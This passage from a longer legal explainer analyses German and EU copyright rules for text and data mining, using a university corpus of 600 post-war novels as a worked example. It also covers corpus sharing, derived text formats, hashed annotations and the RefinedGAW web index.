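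| Sharing | Corpus only, with research partners and reviewers | All copies, with research partners and reviewers, for non-commercial purposes | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Can a contract exclude mining? | No, if concluded from 1 March 2018 | No, if concluded from 1 March 2018 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fee | Yes | Not for the copies | No | No, according to recital 17 | Not settled in the article |

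### What Germany added

Section 44b stays close to Article 4. Section 60d goes further than Article 3, which covers neither independent researchers nor the sharing of a corpus. The 2018 version of section 60d already allowed both, and Germany could keep these permissions because Article 25 of the directive lets member states retain broader exceptions that are compatible with the older directives. The two permissions therefore rest on Article 5(3)(a) of Directive 2001/29/EC, the optional exception for non-commercial research. This is why section 60d(4) requires a non-commercial purpose for sharing, even though a research organisation can qualify for the copying itself under one of the other two criteria.

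A German university's permission to copy works for research mining is more secure than its permission to share the copies. Germany must allow the copying for as long as the directive stands, but it could withdraw the permission to share without breaching Article 3.

According to the Deutscher Bundestag paper, the government's bill would have lifted the 2023 expiry date only for what the directive required. For section 60d, this meant copying and storage by research organisations and heritage institutions. The rights of independent researchers, and everyone's right to share, would have lapsed unless parliament renewed them. In the final act, parliament instead made the whole group of provisions permanent, according to a ministry text reprinted by the Hochschule Kaiserslautern (2021).

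### Why the duty to delete ended

The duty to delete in the 2018 version conflicts with Article 3(2), which gives the institution that made the copies a right to keep them for research. If Germany had kept the duty, a university would have had to delete its copies at the end of each project, even though EU law now entitled it to keep them.

The EU legislature's main example of a reason to keep the copies was checking results. Other researchers can test a finding about ten thousand novels only if the same texts still exist unchanged.

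In a 2020 paper, the economic research institute ZEW noted that the archiving rules of the German Research Foundation (DFG) and the Leibniz Association, a group of research institutes, seemed to contradict the deletion duties in copyright and data protection law. It also found deletion duties in contracts with public data providers, including the Federal Statistical Office. The reform of section 60d removed only one source of this conflict. A corpus that contains personal data is still subject to data protection law, which the directive does not change.

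The current Act still allows storage only where research or verification requires it, while Article 3(2) of the directive allows it "for the purposes of scientific research" without mentioning necessity. The difference may be small, since an institution can usually explain why others might need to check its results. But a publisher could use the German wording against an institution that keeps scanned books without any research planned.

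The duty to delete copies remains under section 44b, because Article 4 of the directive allows storage only for the mining itself. A company that wants to keep its corpus for later checks must show that the checks are still part of the mining, or obtain a licence.

### Why the fee ended

The government's 2017 bill for the first German rule paired wider permissions with payment. By contrast, according to recital 17 of the 2019 directive, member states should not provide for compensation for research mining, because the exception is limited to bodies that carry out scientific research and any harm to rightsholders would therefore be minimal.

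The German government followed the recital and added copies under section 60d(1) to the list of uses that are free of charge under section 60h. VG Wort later objected that EU law had not required this. The objection has some basis, since only the recital mentions payment, not the articles of the directive. But the recital is unusually direct, and a country that kept the fee would have had to explain why it was not following it.

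The government read recital 17 as applying only to Article 3 and found no corresponding statement for Article 4, so it could not rely on the recital as easily for section 44b. The English text can be read differently, because it describes one exception limited to research but then rules out compensation under the "exceptions", in the plural.

The government gave three other reasons for making general mining free:

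- Article 5 of the directive, on teaching, expressly lets member states require payment, and Article 4 does not.
- Rightsholders who object to unpaid mining can reserve the use.
- A fee would have forced users to work out for each copy whether it was merely fleeting, and so free under section 44a, or more lasting, and so subject to payment.

The last reason is the most practical, because a single analysis can involve both kinds of copy many times. The second depends on how easily authors can declare an effective reservation, which is harder when their texts circulate on websites run by others.

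The 2021 act also ended the duty under section 63 to name the source when copying texts for research mining. A team no longer has to credit every title in a corpus merely because it copied the text, although good scholarship will usually require a list of titles.

Section 60h exempts copies made under section 60d(1) from remuneration but does not mention the sharing that section 60d(4) permits. On the wording of the Act, an institution that makes a corpus available to research partners therefore still owes remuneration in principle, if those partners count as a public.

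## Scanning printed books under the present rules

Article 2(2) of the DSM Directive describes the texts that mining analyses as "in digital form", which printed books are not. Section 44b(1) of the German Act adds the word "digitised", which matters for every corpus that starts on paper. As Stieper points out, however, text and data mining is a concept of EU law, so its meaning does not vary with national wording. If the directive excludes printed books, Germany cannot have included them by adding "digitised" to its own statute.

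### Whether the exceptions cover paper

The German government's notes to the 2021 bill, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/27426*, allow users to digitise paper works for mining. They show what Germany intended but do not bind the Court of Justice.

The directive itself provides a stronger argument. "In digital form" describes what the software analyses, whereas the exceptions concern the copying that comes before. By the time the software runs, the scan has put the novel into digital form. Stieper also concludes that section 60d(1) allows digitising analogue sources, along with downloading web content and converting files into machine-readable formats. The choice of beneficiaries supports this reading too. Libraries, archives and museums hold much of their material on paper, so an exception limited to their digital holdings would be of little use to many of them.

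Nothing in the directive requires a text to have been digital before the user copied it, and recital 14 allows for access through "other lawful means". One could still argue that paper is excluded because the EU legislature was thinking of material that is already digital. Recital 8 describes mining as the analysis of information in digital form, and the examples of lawful access in recital 14 also support this reading.

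Non-commercial research has a second legal basis. The 2018 version of section 60d rested on the EU's 2001 copyright directive. It covered scanning, according to the notes in Bundestag paper 18/12329, and Germany kept its wider rules in 2021. A university could therefore defend its scans even if the Court of Justice read Article 3 narrowly. A company would have no such fallback, because section 44b depends on Article 4 alone.

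### An example: six hundred novels

Suppose a group at a public university wants to study how German novels published between 1950 and 2000 describe working life. Of the 600 titles it selects, the university's library holds 250, the group buys 200 second-hand, and it borrows the remaining 150 from other libraries. At about 300 pages per book, the corpus has about 180,000 pages.

As of December 2026, copyright has expired only on works by authors who died in 1955 or earlier. Thomas Mann died in 1955, so *Der Erwählte* (1951) and *Felix Krull* (1954) are out of copyright, but almost everything else on the list is still protected. For the protected books, the group must rely on section 60d, and a public university qualifies through its state mandate.

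**Lawful access.** This is easiest to establish for the 250 novels in the university library. Stieper considers access lawful for everything in a library's holdings, including books it bought or received as legal deposit and digital copies it made to preserve or restore a work. If the library has already made preservation scans of some of the novels, the group can use those files instead of scanning the books again.

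The recitals and the German notes give only digital examples of lawful access, but owning a lawfully sold second-hand book fits "other lawful means" very well. Talke, in *Urheberrecht in Bildung, Wissenschaft und Kulturerbe*, a guide for libraries and other cultural institutions, explains that paper is simpler than digital media here because legislation sets what the buyer of a printed book may do with it, and the same rules apply to every book. The buyer may also resell the copy, because the author's control over its distribution ends with the first authorised sale. A second-hand paperback is therefore as good a source as a new one, although neither the author nor the publisher earns anything from that purchase.

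The 150 borrowed novels also qualify. The government accepted interlibrary loans as a source in 2017, and the lawful access requirement, added since then, is no reason to treat loans differently. But the lending library can set terms for the use of its own property, such as forbidding flatbed scanning of a fragile binding. The group cannot invoke section 60g against such a term, because that section stops rightsholders from relying on restrictive agreements, and the lending library is not normally one.

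The group will return the books after a few weeks but will go on copying the files whenever it corrects or backs them up. On a very strict reading, it might need lawful access to the book each time. That reading is hard to reconcile with section 60d(5), which lets a university keep its copies for as long as the research needs them. A university that may keep a file must also be able to work with it. Since the group will no longer have the books, it should record where and when it borrowed each one.

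The group may scan every novel in full, because section 60d sets no percentage limit. It may scan a book again if the first scan was poor. Unlike the 2018 version, the current version does not tie the permission to making a corpus. Stieper concludes from this that the permission covers repeated copying during the analysis, including copies in working memory. The group does not have to separate temporary copies from lasting ones, as it would have to if it relied on section 44a for the temporary ones.

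The number of books is irrelevant as well, so the group could begin with one novel to test its software.

**Changes to the text.** Section 23(3) covers purely technical changes, such as converting page images into text. The group will want to go further, for example by reducing every word to its dictionary form, so that the software counts *arbeitete* and *gearbeitet* together, and by replacing characters' names with placeholders so that they do not distort the results.

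Legal writers disagree about whether the mining exceptions cover such changes. Some hold that the changes adapt the work and need the author's consent. The Court of Justice's second Infopaq decision, from 2012, gives this view some support. It held that the exception for temporary copies does not cover copying that alters the work during the technical process. Stieper doubts that this reasoning applies to the mining exceptions, because the Court relied on the condition that temporary copies have no economic significance of their own. The mining exceptions have no such condition. They even presuppose a gain beyond ordinary use of the work, namely the information that the analysis yields.

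Under Stieper's test, a change must be necessary to find the patterns or make them available for analysis. He interprets section 62, the general ban on altering works, by the same test. The dictionary forms pass easily, and the placeholders pass if the method requires them. A shortened edition of a novel for students would fail because its purpose is reading. The group should therefore record the reason for each kind of change, which good research practice would require anyway.

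### Who may do the scanning

In practice the university library will do much of the work. If the library is legally part of the university, its copying counts as the university's, and Stieper considers it irrelevant whether the library could also claim the exception in its own name. Its staff can scan the novels, prepare the corpus to the group's specifications and hand over the files. Handing them over does not make the works available to the public, because only particular researchers receive them, and does not trigger the payment due when a library sends copies to its users.

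Section 60d(1) allows copying but, unlike some other exceptions, does not expressly allow a beneficiary to have others make the copies. This omission does not matter within one university, because the library is part of the same institution.

The position is different if a separate institution holds some of the books, for example if a state library has 30 of the novels only in reference copies that it does not lend. Stieper thinks the library may scan them for the group and prepare the text, as long as it acts as an "extended arm" of the university in a specific project. He reasons that if the rule on private partners lets a university work with a company, the university must also be allowed to work with a library, which is itself a beneficiary.

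His conditions are that the state library uses the corpus only for that project and does not keep it for other users. The two institutions should set out in a contract what the corpus is for, how much it covers and how long it will be used. He also says that a library may not prepare corpora for research projects that do not yet exist, although the Hamburg Regional Court took a more generous view in the LAION case.

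A library can also mine its own holdings, but only if it is doing its own research and hopes to learn something from the analysis. Recital 8 supports this condition, because it justifies including heritage institutions by the research they may do alongside their main work. A library that trained software to study its own novels would qualify, but one that only supplied texts to others would have to rely on their research purpose.

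The group could also pay a commercial firm to scan the 200 second-hand books. According to Stieper, the university may use a private partner's technology and may even have the partner carry out the analysis. The firm is unlikely to have decisive influence over the university or preferential access to its findings. The official English translation, published online by the Federal Office of Justice, refers to a company with "a certain degree of influence", but the authoritative German text reads *bestimmenden Einfluss*, or decisive influence. It is less certain whether an independent scholar may hire such a firm, because the Act contains no comparable rule for individual researchers.

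### Keeping 600 readable novels secure

Section 60d(5) requires appropriate precautions against unauthorised use, but neither the Act nor the government's notes list particular measures. Preventing leaks seems important because the group will hold about 600 complete, readable novels, many of which publishers may still sell. A leak would do the kind of harm that led publishers to ask in 2017 for a duty to delete.

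A closed university server with named accounts and an access log would be a reasonable minimum for storing the corpus. The page images deserve more protection than the processed text, because they are the closest substitute for the book and most members of the group need them only to check a doubtful passage. The group could keep the images in a separate folder that fewer accounts can open. A commercial scanning firm should have to delete its copies after delivery, since it has no research purpose of its own to justify keeping them.

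### The same novels in a company's hands

A software company might want the same 600 novels to develop a commercial writing tool. It cannot use section 60d unless it meets the definition of a research organisation, so it must rely on section 44b. It too may scan whole books, because the permission to digitise does not depend on a research purpose.

The company needs lawful access to the books, which it gets by buying them or borrowing them from a public library. Borrowing does not give it the library's privileges, however. Stieper denies that anyone who uses a library's services can claim the exception for heritage institutions, because that would blur the boundary between the two mining rules. A researcher with a library card must personally qualify under section 60d, and a company with one can rely only on section 44b.

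The company's position is weaker than the university's because it must delete the scans after the mining and respect reservations.

Section 44b requires a reservation of rights against text and data mining to be machine-readable only for works accessible online, where software has to recognise it. A person has to open a printed book before scanning it, so a sentence in the imprint, the page with the publication details, can be enough.

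The reservation must be express, but it is less clear what else it must contain. Recent German books often contain a notice that reserves text and data mining by name and cites section 44b, and such a reservation is hard to dispute.

The company's novels date from 1950 to 2000, before this exception existed. Many books of that period carry only the words "all rights reserved". Others have a longer notice that forbids reproducing the text or processing it electronically without the publisher's written permission. The short formula hardly singles out any particular use, and it would be odd to treat it as an express reservation against a technique its author may never have heard of. The longer notice is a harder case because mining involves electronic processing of the text. A court could accept it as sufficiently express, or it could hold that a publisher could not reserve a use under section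 44b before that section existed. A cautious company would treat the longer notice as effective.

Reissues raise a further difficulty. The 1962 first edition of a novel may have no reservation, while the publisher's 2024 paperback of the same text has one. Section 44b(3) permits mining only if the rightsholder has not reserved the use, and it does not limit the reservation to a particular edition. If that wording is decisive, the company cannot avoid the reservation by scanning an old copy. One could also argue that the reservation does not cover the first edition, because its buyer cannot know what a reprint published decades later will contain.

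If a publisher also sells the novel as a downloadable e-book, someone could argue that the work is accessible online and that a printed reservation no longer suffices. The company could then lawfully scan the paperback despite its notice, unless the publisher had also declared a machine-readable reservation. This result fits the wording badly if "accessible online" means that the text can be called up on an open website, since the text of a purchased e-book usually cannot. It also fits the purpose badly, because the rule protects automated collection from the web, and paperbacks are not collected that way. The better reading is that the printed notice is effective against anyone who copies from print.

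These questions matter more because the company would have to prove, for each novel, that there was no reservation. Scanning the imprint page along with the text gives it evidence about the copy it used, but not about other editions. If a publisher declares a reservation in 2027, the company's scans from 2026 remain lawful, but it could not safely scan the same novel again after that.

Under section 44b, the company cannot share the files with business partners if those partners count as a public. American law treats the scanning of purchased books quite differently, and how a company obtained its copies matters a great deal there.

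### Why an archive for reading is not covered

Once the 600 novels exist as searchable files, people may want to read them on screen, but the mining exceptions do not permit copying for that purpose. According to the government's notes, the exceptions do not cover acts aimed solely at collecting and storing content to create digital parallel archives. Mining copies are free of charge because they serve to extract information, which copyright does not protect. A reading copy gives its user the novel itself, which the author and publisher sell.

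Stieper applies the same distinction to copies generally. Section 60d covers copies that enable the analysis, but not copies that result from it or that open up some further use of the source material. His example of an excluded case is the automated analysis of a database to build another database with the same contents.

The word "solely" in the government's notes leaves some room for reading the scans. A researcher who opens a scan to check whether the software misread a sentence is verifying a result, and a scholar who reads a passage that the analysis picked out is still working on the project. The limit lies somewhere beyond this, where the files begin to replace the library copies. The group could not justify a reading platform for seminars by having mined the texts first.

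Under the general rule in section 53(4), nobody may copy essentially all of a book without consent, except by hand or in a few special cases. One covers books that have been out of print for at least two years. Another covers personal archives, but only for copies on paper or for purely analogue use. A private reader therefore may not scan a whole current novel to read on a tablet. Permission to scan 600 complete books is a large concession by comparison, which explains why it is tied to a specific purpose.

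Heritage institutions can create a public reading archive under separate rules unrelated to mining. Under section 61d they may copy unavailable works from their holdings and put them on non-commercial websites, but only if no representative collecting society manages the rights for that type of work. They must announce the project on a portal run by the EU's intellectual property office and wait six months, and the rightsholder can object at any time. Where there is such a society, they need its licence instead.

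### What sections 60c and 60e add

Researchers who use section 60d keep their rights under the other exceptions. Section 60c, on scientific research generally, covers reading as well as analysis and does not require lawful access. Scholars may copy up to 75 per cent of a work for their own research and up to 15 per cent to share with a specifically limited circle of people. Stieper notes that a corpus usually needs complete texts, at least as an intermediate step, so section 60c cannot replace section 60d. It can fill small gaps, and he mentions storing a lawful corpus in a cloud outside the mining project, within the same limits.

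These limits do not apply to out-of-commerce works, which section 60c(3) allows researchers to use in full. This could matter a great deal for novels from 1950 to 2000, many of which publishers stopped selling long ago. The group could rely on section 60c to copy those novels in full, and could then read them too. But it would have to establish title by title that a novel is out of commerce, and name the source of each work, which it does not have to do when copying under section 60d. The law also entitles authors to payment, which comes through the levies on copying devices and storage media.

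Section 60e lets a non-commercial public library copy works from its holdings for purposes such as preservation and indexing. The only example in the government's 2017 notes, according to Stieper, is the creation of searchable PDF files. Indexing means assigning search terms to documents so that users can find them, and Stieper accepts copies for AI tools that do this. A library could thus scan its 250 novels so that a catalogue search for "coal mine" finds the right titles, and it would owe no payment for these copies.

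However, the library may use the scans only internally. Readers can use the search tool, which may consult the scans in the background, but they cannot have the scans themselves. Stieper does not think section 60e is a sufficient basis for training a language model, because the model separates information from the individual works, whereas an index points back to them. He suggests that a library could train a model under section 60d for research on its collection, and let the model draw on a reference file made under section 60e to answer questions about particular books.

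Two other parts of section 60e set a limit of 10 per cent of a work. One covers copies that library users make per session at a reading terminal, and the other covers copies that a library sends them in response to an individual order. For a 300-page novel, the limit is 30 pages. A remote library therefore cannot send the group a complete scan as an ordinary copy order. It can lend the printed book, which the group may then scan in full, or it can join the project as a partner. This result is somewhat absurd, but it follows from the different purposes of the provisions. Copy delivery serves readers in general, whatever they do with the pages.

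| Provision | Who may use it | Share of a 300-page novel | Payment owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 60d, research mining | Research organisations, heritage institutions, non-commercial researchers | All 300 pages | No |
| Section 44b, general mining | Anyone, unless the rightsholder has reserved the use | All 300 pages | No |
| Section 60c, own research | Non-commercial researchers | 225 pages; all if out of commerce | Yes |
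| Section 60c, sharing with a limited circle | Non-commercial researchers | 45 pages; all if out of commerce | Yes |
| Section 60e, indexing | Non-commercial public libraries, for internal use | All 300 pages | No |
| Section 60e, terminals | Library users, for non-commercial purposes | 30 pages per session; all if out of commerce | Yes |
| Section 60e, copies to order | Library users, for non-commercial purposes | 30 pages | Yes |

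### E-books and contracts that forbid mining

The group might avoid some scanning by using e-books that the library already licenses, but contract terms would then apply instead of the uniform rules for printed books. Talke reports that research libraries sign hundreds of different contracts for electronic resources, with detailed terms that vary by provider. Many of these contracts forbid mining.

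Stieper distinguishes the effect of such a ban under copyright law from its effect under contract law. Section 60d limits the author's right itself, and a contract cannot enlarge that right again. A university that mines an e-book despite the ban therefore does not infringe copyright, whatever the date of the contract or the law governing it. Section 60g(1) also rules out contractual claims by the publisher for damages or an agreed penalty.

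Some licences choose foreign law, under which section 60g might not apply. Stieper thinks it still applies to copying in Germany. He argues that the section is so closely tied to the copyright exceptions that the law of the country of use must govern both. Alternatively, a German court could treat it as an overriding mandatory provision, which applies regardless of the law the parties chose. He concedes that such provisions must remain rare in private law. Legal writers have hardly discussed the question, so a publisher abroad could still contest the section's application.

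That leaves contracts from before 1 March 2018, which section 137o exempts from section 60g. The legislature was free to do this in 2017, when EU law did not require a mining exception. But Article 7(1) of the directive has no cut-off date. Article 26(2) protects acts concluded and rights acquired before 7 June 2021, and a publisher could claim that its old contract is such a right. Stieper argues in response that Article 26(2) mainly protects completed uses. The directive was meant to remove the uncertainty caused by licence terms that exclude mining, and exempting long-running contracts would prolong that uncertainty for years.

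He thinks that the German legislature overlooked section 137o in 2021. In its notes, the government claims that section 60g already meets the requirements of Article 7 but does not mention the exemption. On this view, courts can correct the oversight by not applying section 137o to research mining. They would have to set aside the provision's plain wording, but the BGH has accepted doing so where the legislature intended to comply with a directive and wrongly believed it had. Until a court decides, a university with an old e-book contract could be sued for breach of contract, but not for copyright infringement. It can avoid the question for any of the 600 novels that its library also holds in print by scanning the printed copy.

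## Passing a corpus on, and what can be published instead

Scanning and correcting hundreds of books takes a lot of work, so other scholars will want to reuse the files. Reviewers will also want to check them. German law lets a university keep such a corpus for research but restricts who else may see it. Researchers have therefore looked for things they can publish instead of the texts.

### Who may receive the files

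Sending a corpus to one named colleague usually does not make it available to the public. To share it with a larger group, a university must rely on section 60d(4) of the Copyright Act, which covers non-commercial joint research and quality checks.

For joint research, a corpus may be shared only with a specifically limited circle of people. If a group in Leipzig joins a study of working life in 600 post-war novels, the university can give its members accounts, because it knows who they are and they work on the same project. It cannot open the corpus to all its staff or to everyone in a scholarly association. Karina Grisse reached the same conclusion in her 2020 chapter in Raue and Schöch, under the earlier version of the law, which used the same phrase. She ruled out release to a large research network, across a university or on a website, because the number of possible recipients would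 be indefinite.

Individual third parties may see the corpus to check the quality of the research. This covers peer reviewers, and because the wording does not mention journals, an outside scholar who doubts a published result could argue that she qualifies too. But the university would have to give each such person access individually, and it could not attach the novels to the article for all readers to download.

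Access must end when the joint research or the review is over. A university that keeps the corpus on its own server can close the accounts. If it has sent out copies, its duty is less clear, because the Act requires it to stop making the files available but does not mention copies that recipients already have. A partner university that made its own copies for the mining can probably rely on section 60d(5) to keep them. A reviewer has no comparable right and should delete them.

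Section 60d(5) then allows the university to keep the corpus securely, but whether it may use the stored files for a new question is disputed. Raue and Schöch read Article 3(2) of the DSM Directive as allowing researchers to keep a corpus and use it for further research. Grisse doubted that the directive would settle the matter. The wider reading fits the current text better, since both provisions refer to scientific research in general and not to the original project. But in February 2022 Kleinkopf still listed reuse among the open questions and reported that researchers often avoid it because of the uncertainty.

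Even on the wider reading, only the institution that holds the corpus benefits. A second university with its own research question cannot obtain the files under section 60d(4) unless the two institutions make the research a joint project.

When researchers share a corpus across borders, the law of the country for which an author claims protection determines whether someone has infringed copyright there, as Karolina Benedyk explains in Raue and Schöch. If a partner abroad downloads the corpus, the German permission does not cover the copy made there, and the partner's country may have no equivalent rule. A group that put protected texts on a website accessible worldwide could in theory face claims in courts across the EU.

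### Why the permission stops there

The permission to share rests on the older EU exception for non-commercial research and must satisfy the three-step test. Raue and Schöch write that the legislature faced a dilemma because it could hardly protect rightsholders' legitimate interest in continuing to sell their works if it set no limit on making texts available.

Publishers want to protect their mining licences as well as their book sales. According to Raue and Schöch, large publishers offer access for mining through programming interfaces and usually forbid customers to pass the corpus on. Some let researchers analyse the texts only with the provider's own tools, which prevents them from downloading or annotating the texts. A freely circulating corpus would compete with both mining licences and book sales, and nobody could recall a complete set of readable novels once it had leaked.

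This is a strong argument against open publication, but a weaker one against giving the corpus to another university that has the same 600 novels in its library. That university may already scan them without paying, so the publisher loses no sale if the university receives the files instead. But every additional copy can leak, and a publisher cannot easily check whether the recipient has lawful access to every title. A trusted repository could check this, but Germany has not set one up.

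### What the limit costs research

Other scholars cannot fully test a result without the texts behind it. Raue and Schöch point out that publishing a language model without its training data makes the results harder to reproduce, and therefore less likely to gain acceptance abroad. Reference datasets for comparing methods also work only if everyone can use the same texts.

Many scholars avoid the problem by choosing older books. In computer-based literary studies, the usable period begins around 1800, because text recognition works poorly on earlier print, and ends around 1920, because later books are too likely to still be in copyright. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (Amalvy, Labatut and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most recent novels in LitBank, a widely used annotated collection, date from 1922. Software trained on such texts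 may perform worse on modern ones. Old novels are also poor test material for large language models, because the models have often been trained on them.

Researchers who work on recent texts have compromised in different ways. One team published only the first chapters of contemporary novels. Another, which extracted character networks from Korean television dramas, withheld even the titles. A third asked every author in its fan fiction collection for consent, an approach that Amalvy and colleagues consider unrealistic even for fairly small corpora.

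The same uncertainty affects large publicly funded projects. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski 2026) draws on eight interviews with people who build open language models and text collections, mostly at European research institutions. Its main example is HPLT, a project that spent 6 million euros cleaning web text and produced 50 terabytes in 200 languages. It is unclear whether the project may share the result, so other teams have to process similar raw material again. One interviewee had hoped to justify release for replication under the verification clause in Article 3, but lawyers considered the clause too weak.

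*RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev et al., 2026) cites this study for the claim that uncertainty prevents European consortia from releasing corpora they have already built. The study itself is more cautious. It reports doubts and defensive legal advice, but it does not count withheld corpora, and it lists HPLT among the datasets that European developers train on. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for a larger public domain, commissioned the study, so it is not a neutral survey. The clearest example of a withheld corpus is the one Idahl and colleagues built from 122 million texts on German academic websites, for which they published a catalogue without the texts.

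The interviewees asked for a right, which contracts could not exclude, to host training texts securely and share them across borders for verification, peer review and bias testing. Section 60d(4) already grants part of this right, and one interviewee's solution for now is to work under such national laws. The alternative is an agreement with the holder of the texts. After two years of negotiation, Slovenia's National Library agreed in June 2026 to open its digitised collection, including works in copyright, to the developers of a Slovenian language model. In return, the developers must give the resulting datasets to the library, which can then offer them to new research projects.

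### Derived text formats

Derived text formats avoid these limits because copyright no longer protects what is left of the text. A program creates them once from the full text, and anyone may then publish and download the result. Raue and Schöch set out the idea in 2020 after two expert workshops of the German Research Foundation (DFG).

An invented twelve-word sentence shows how it works: "The miner left the house before dawn, and the house stayed dark." The table leaves out capitals and punctuation.

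| Format | What remains of the sentence | What researchers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | the 3, house 2, and 1, before 1, dark 1, dawn 1, left 1, miner 1, stayed 1 | Attribute authorship, find topics and typical vocabulary |
| Two-word sequences, counted | the house 2, and the 1, before dawn 1, dawn and 1, house before 1, house stayed 1, left the 1, miner left 1, stayed dark 1, the miner 1 | Also compare phrases between periods or genres |
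| Word order scrambled in segments of six | house the before miner the left / stayed the dawn dark house and | As for word counts, and follow changes through the book |
| Function words removed, order kept | miner left house dawn house stayed dark | Study subject matter and, roughly, the course of events |
| Base forms, order kept | the miner leave the house before dawn and the house stay dark | Nearly everything except the study of inflection |

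Word counts are enough for authorship attribution, which compares an anonymous text with the vocabulary of known writers. They also support topic modelling, which finds groups of words that often occur together. They are useless for methods that depend on exact word order, such as detecting borrowed passages, training language models and most kinds of sentiment analysis.

A list of word counts is legally the safest format, except for very short texts, where a reader might be able to put the words back in order. Grisse does not regard such a list as a copy, because it shows only how often each word occurs, which is unprotected information.

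**Word sequences**, known as n-grams, preserve set phrases, but they overlap, so a reader can join them back together. A reader who uses every two-word entry in the table exactly as often as it occurs can build only two versions of the sentence, the original and one that begins "the house before dawn and the miner left", which makes little sense. With three-word sequences, only the original is possible. Publishing n-grams for a single novel would therefore come close to publishing the novel.

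Raue and Schöch suggest counting word sequences across a large group of texts, such as all novels from one decade, and deleting the rare ones. Sequences of up to five words are then normally safe to publish. Researchers can still compare decades or genres, but they can no longer study individual books.

**Scrambling** keeps the segments in order and mixes the words within each one. If the mixing is random, this preserves the same information as separate word counts for each segment. Researchers can see that a topic appears early in a novel and fades later, and many methods based on word frequency work better with such segments than with totals for a whole book. Segments of six words are far too short, because anyone can guess the original statement, for example that the miner left the house. Raue and Schöch consider segments of about 50 to 100 words sufficient to make the original text almost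 impossible to reconstruct.

**Formats that keep the word order** are much riskier. Grisse concludes that a novel whose words are reduced to their base forms is still an adapted copy, because the plot remains recognisable. Whether deleting articles, prepositions and other function words is enough depends on how many are removed, and no general rule exists that a program could apply to thousands of books.

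Researchers can also turn words into vectors, lists of numbers that represent how the words are used. If each word always has the same vector, anyone with the underlying model can largely recover the text. In 2020, Grisse thought vectors that also depend on a word's context were practically irreversible. Language models have since become much better at reconstructing text, so a library should test a format against current models before publishing anything in it.

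### When copyright falls away

Raue and Schöch require that the protected elements no longer be recognisable and that nobody be able to reconstruct the original with proportionate effort. To judge recognisability, Grisse proposes taking the perspective of an average reader who has no prior knowledge but can compare the two versions directly. Whether the author can still recognise the work does not matter.

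Length alone does not determine whether a surviving fragment is protected. Jotzo explains in *Der Schutz großer Textbestände nach dem UrhG* that single words and short phrases are normally unprotected, but he mentions an anagram and short poems as exceptions. Conversely, courts often deny protection to long but purely descriptive tender documents. In novels, several consecutive sentences are very likely to be protected.

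A large collection of fragments may therefore contain a few protected ones by accident. Raue and Schöch would excuse them under section 57 of the Copyright Act, which covers works that are an insignificant accessory to something else. They reason that users analyse the collection statistically and do not notice individual phrases. Grisse is more cautious because the courts have not yet worked out how this rule applies to texts.

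The second condition is legally less certain. Grisse compares a derived format to a jigsaw puzzle, which still copies its picture when the pieces are mixed up. But a puzzle is meant to be put together, whereas researchers use a derived format to obtain and check findings. She therefore thinks one can argue that a theoretical possibility of reconstruction does no harm, provided the publisher of the format does not also supply the tools for it. Because no court had decided this, she advised designing formats so that reconstruction is impossible or produces only poor results.

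Making the format also requires a legal basis, because the program has to load the full text. The exception for fleeting copies, section 44a, can cover this step if the software deletes the text automatically, but it does not cover scanning the book beforehand. Grisse doubts that a mining exception applies when texts are converted for other people's future use rather than for a particular research project. The safest starting point is a digital copy that the institution already holds lawfully, such as a library's preservation scan.

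### Hashed words with open annotations

Derived formats are of little help to a scholar who has marked every personal name in a novel, because each mark is tied to a word at a particular point in the text. Amalvy and colleagues have developed a way to publish such annotations without the text. A program transfers them to the recipient's copy of the same novel.

The method uses a hash function, which turns any input into a code that nobody can calculate backwards. The creator of the corpus applies a standard one, SHA-256, to each word and punctuation mark. The full 64-character codes would offer no protection, since an attacker could hash every word in a dictionary and look up the matches. The program therefore shortens each code so that many words share it. In the test corpus, each word shared its code with 118 others on average when the codes had two characters, and with about six others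 when they had three.

The creator publishes the shortened codes in the order of the text, with the annotations in plain form beside them. The recipient runs the same program on their own copy, and it lines up the two sequences of codes. Where the codes match, the recipient's word receives the annotation. To handle differences between the copies, further steps try other ways of splitting or capitalising a word, use a language model to suggest missing words, or reuse a match from elsewhere in the book.

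Amalvy and colleagues tested this with three editions each of *Frankenstein*, *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*, using two-character codes. When the recipient's edition was close to the creator's, the program placed between 98.7 and 99.79 per cent of the words correctly. With heavily revised editions, the error rate rose to as much as 8 per cent. Names were harder to place than other words. In *Moby Dick*, errors affected 0.82 per cent of all words but 3.52 per cent of the marked names.

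Scanning errors matter more for a corpus made from print. When the researchers simulated poor text recognition, with about one word in five wrong, the error rate was 6.66 per cent. That is acceptable for some statistical studies, but probably not for a close study of a single character. All three novels are in English, so a German corpus would need a language model trained on German to suggest missing words.

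The main weakness is the risk of reconstruction, because the surrounding words often reveal which of the words sharing a code is the right one. Amalvy and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot know this, and that their correction steps help only people who already have a very similar text. But suppose a language model gives the correct next word a probability of only 2 per cent. All other words share the remaining 98 per cent, and two characters allow 256 codes, so the other words with the right code have only about 0.4 per cent between them. The correct word is then about five times as likely as all the others with that code combined.

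An attacker who repeated this word by word could probably recover much of a novel without owning a copy. The researchers do not report testing such an attack. They used a small language model for a different task, filling gaps in a text that the recipient already had. One-character codes would be safer, because there are only 16 of them and the rivals in the example would have about 6 per cent, but they cause more errors in placing the annotations.

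The method preserves the complete word order, which matters legally. If someone can recover the novel with moderate effort, the codes fail the second condition for derived formats, even though no reader would recognise the novel in them. Annotating each code with the word's base form amounts to publishing most of the novel, however good the codes are. For a book that is still on sale, word counts are much safer.

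The method also saves less work with printed books than with digital texts. A second university that receives the annotations still has to scan the novels, and it needs its own lawful access and its own copyright exception to do so.

### An index and a tool to fetch the texts

RefinedGAW uses a simpler approach, similar to that of LAION, a German association that published links to images instead of the images themselves. It is based on 26 snapshots of the websites of German universities and other institutions that award doctorates, taken between 2012 and 2025. The texts total 314 billion tokens. Idahl and colleagues published only an index of web addresses, dates, text lengths and automatically assigned labels for properties such as subject and intended audience. A separate program fetches the pages a user selects, extracts the text again and checks whether it matches the original.

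In a test on 3 August 2026, the program could still download 36 per cent of the web pages and 40 per cent of the PDF files in the index. It reproduced the stored text exactly for only 5 per cent of the pages and 8 per cent of the PDFs. Of the web pages collected in February 2013, 19 per cent were still available, compared with 75 per cent of those from June 2025. The index is useful for finding and selecting material, but a second team cannot use it to repeat a study on the same texts.

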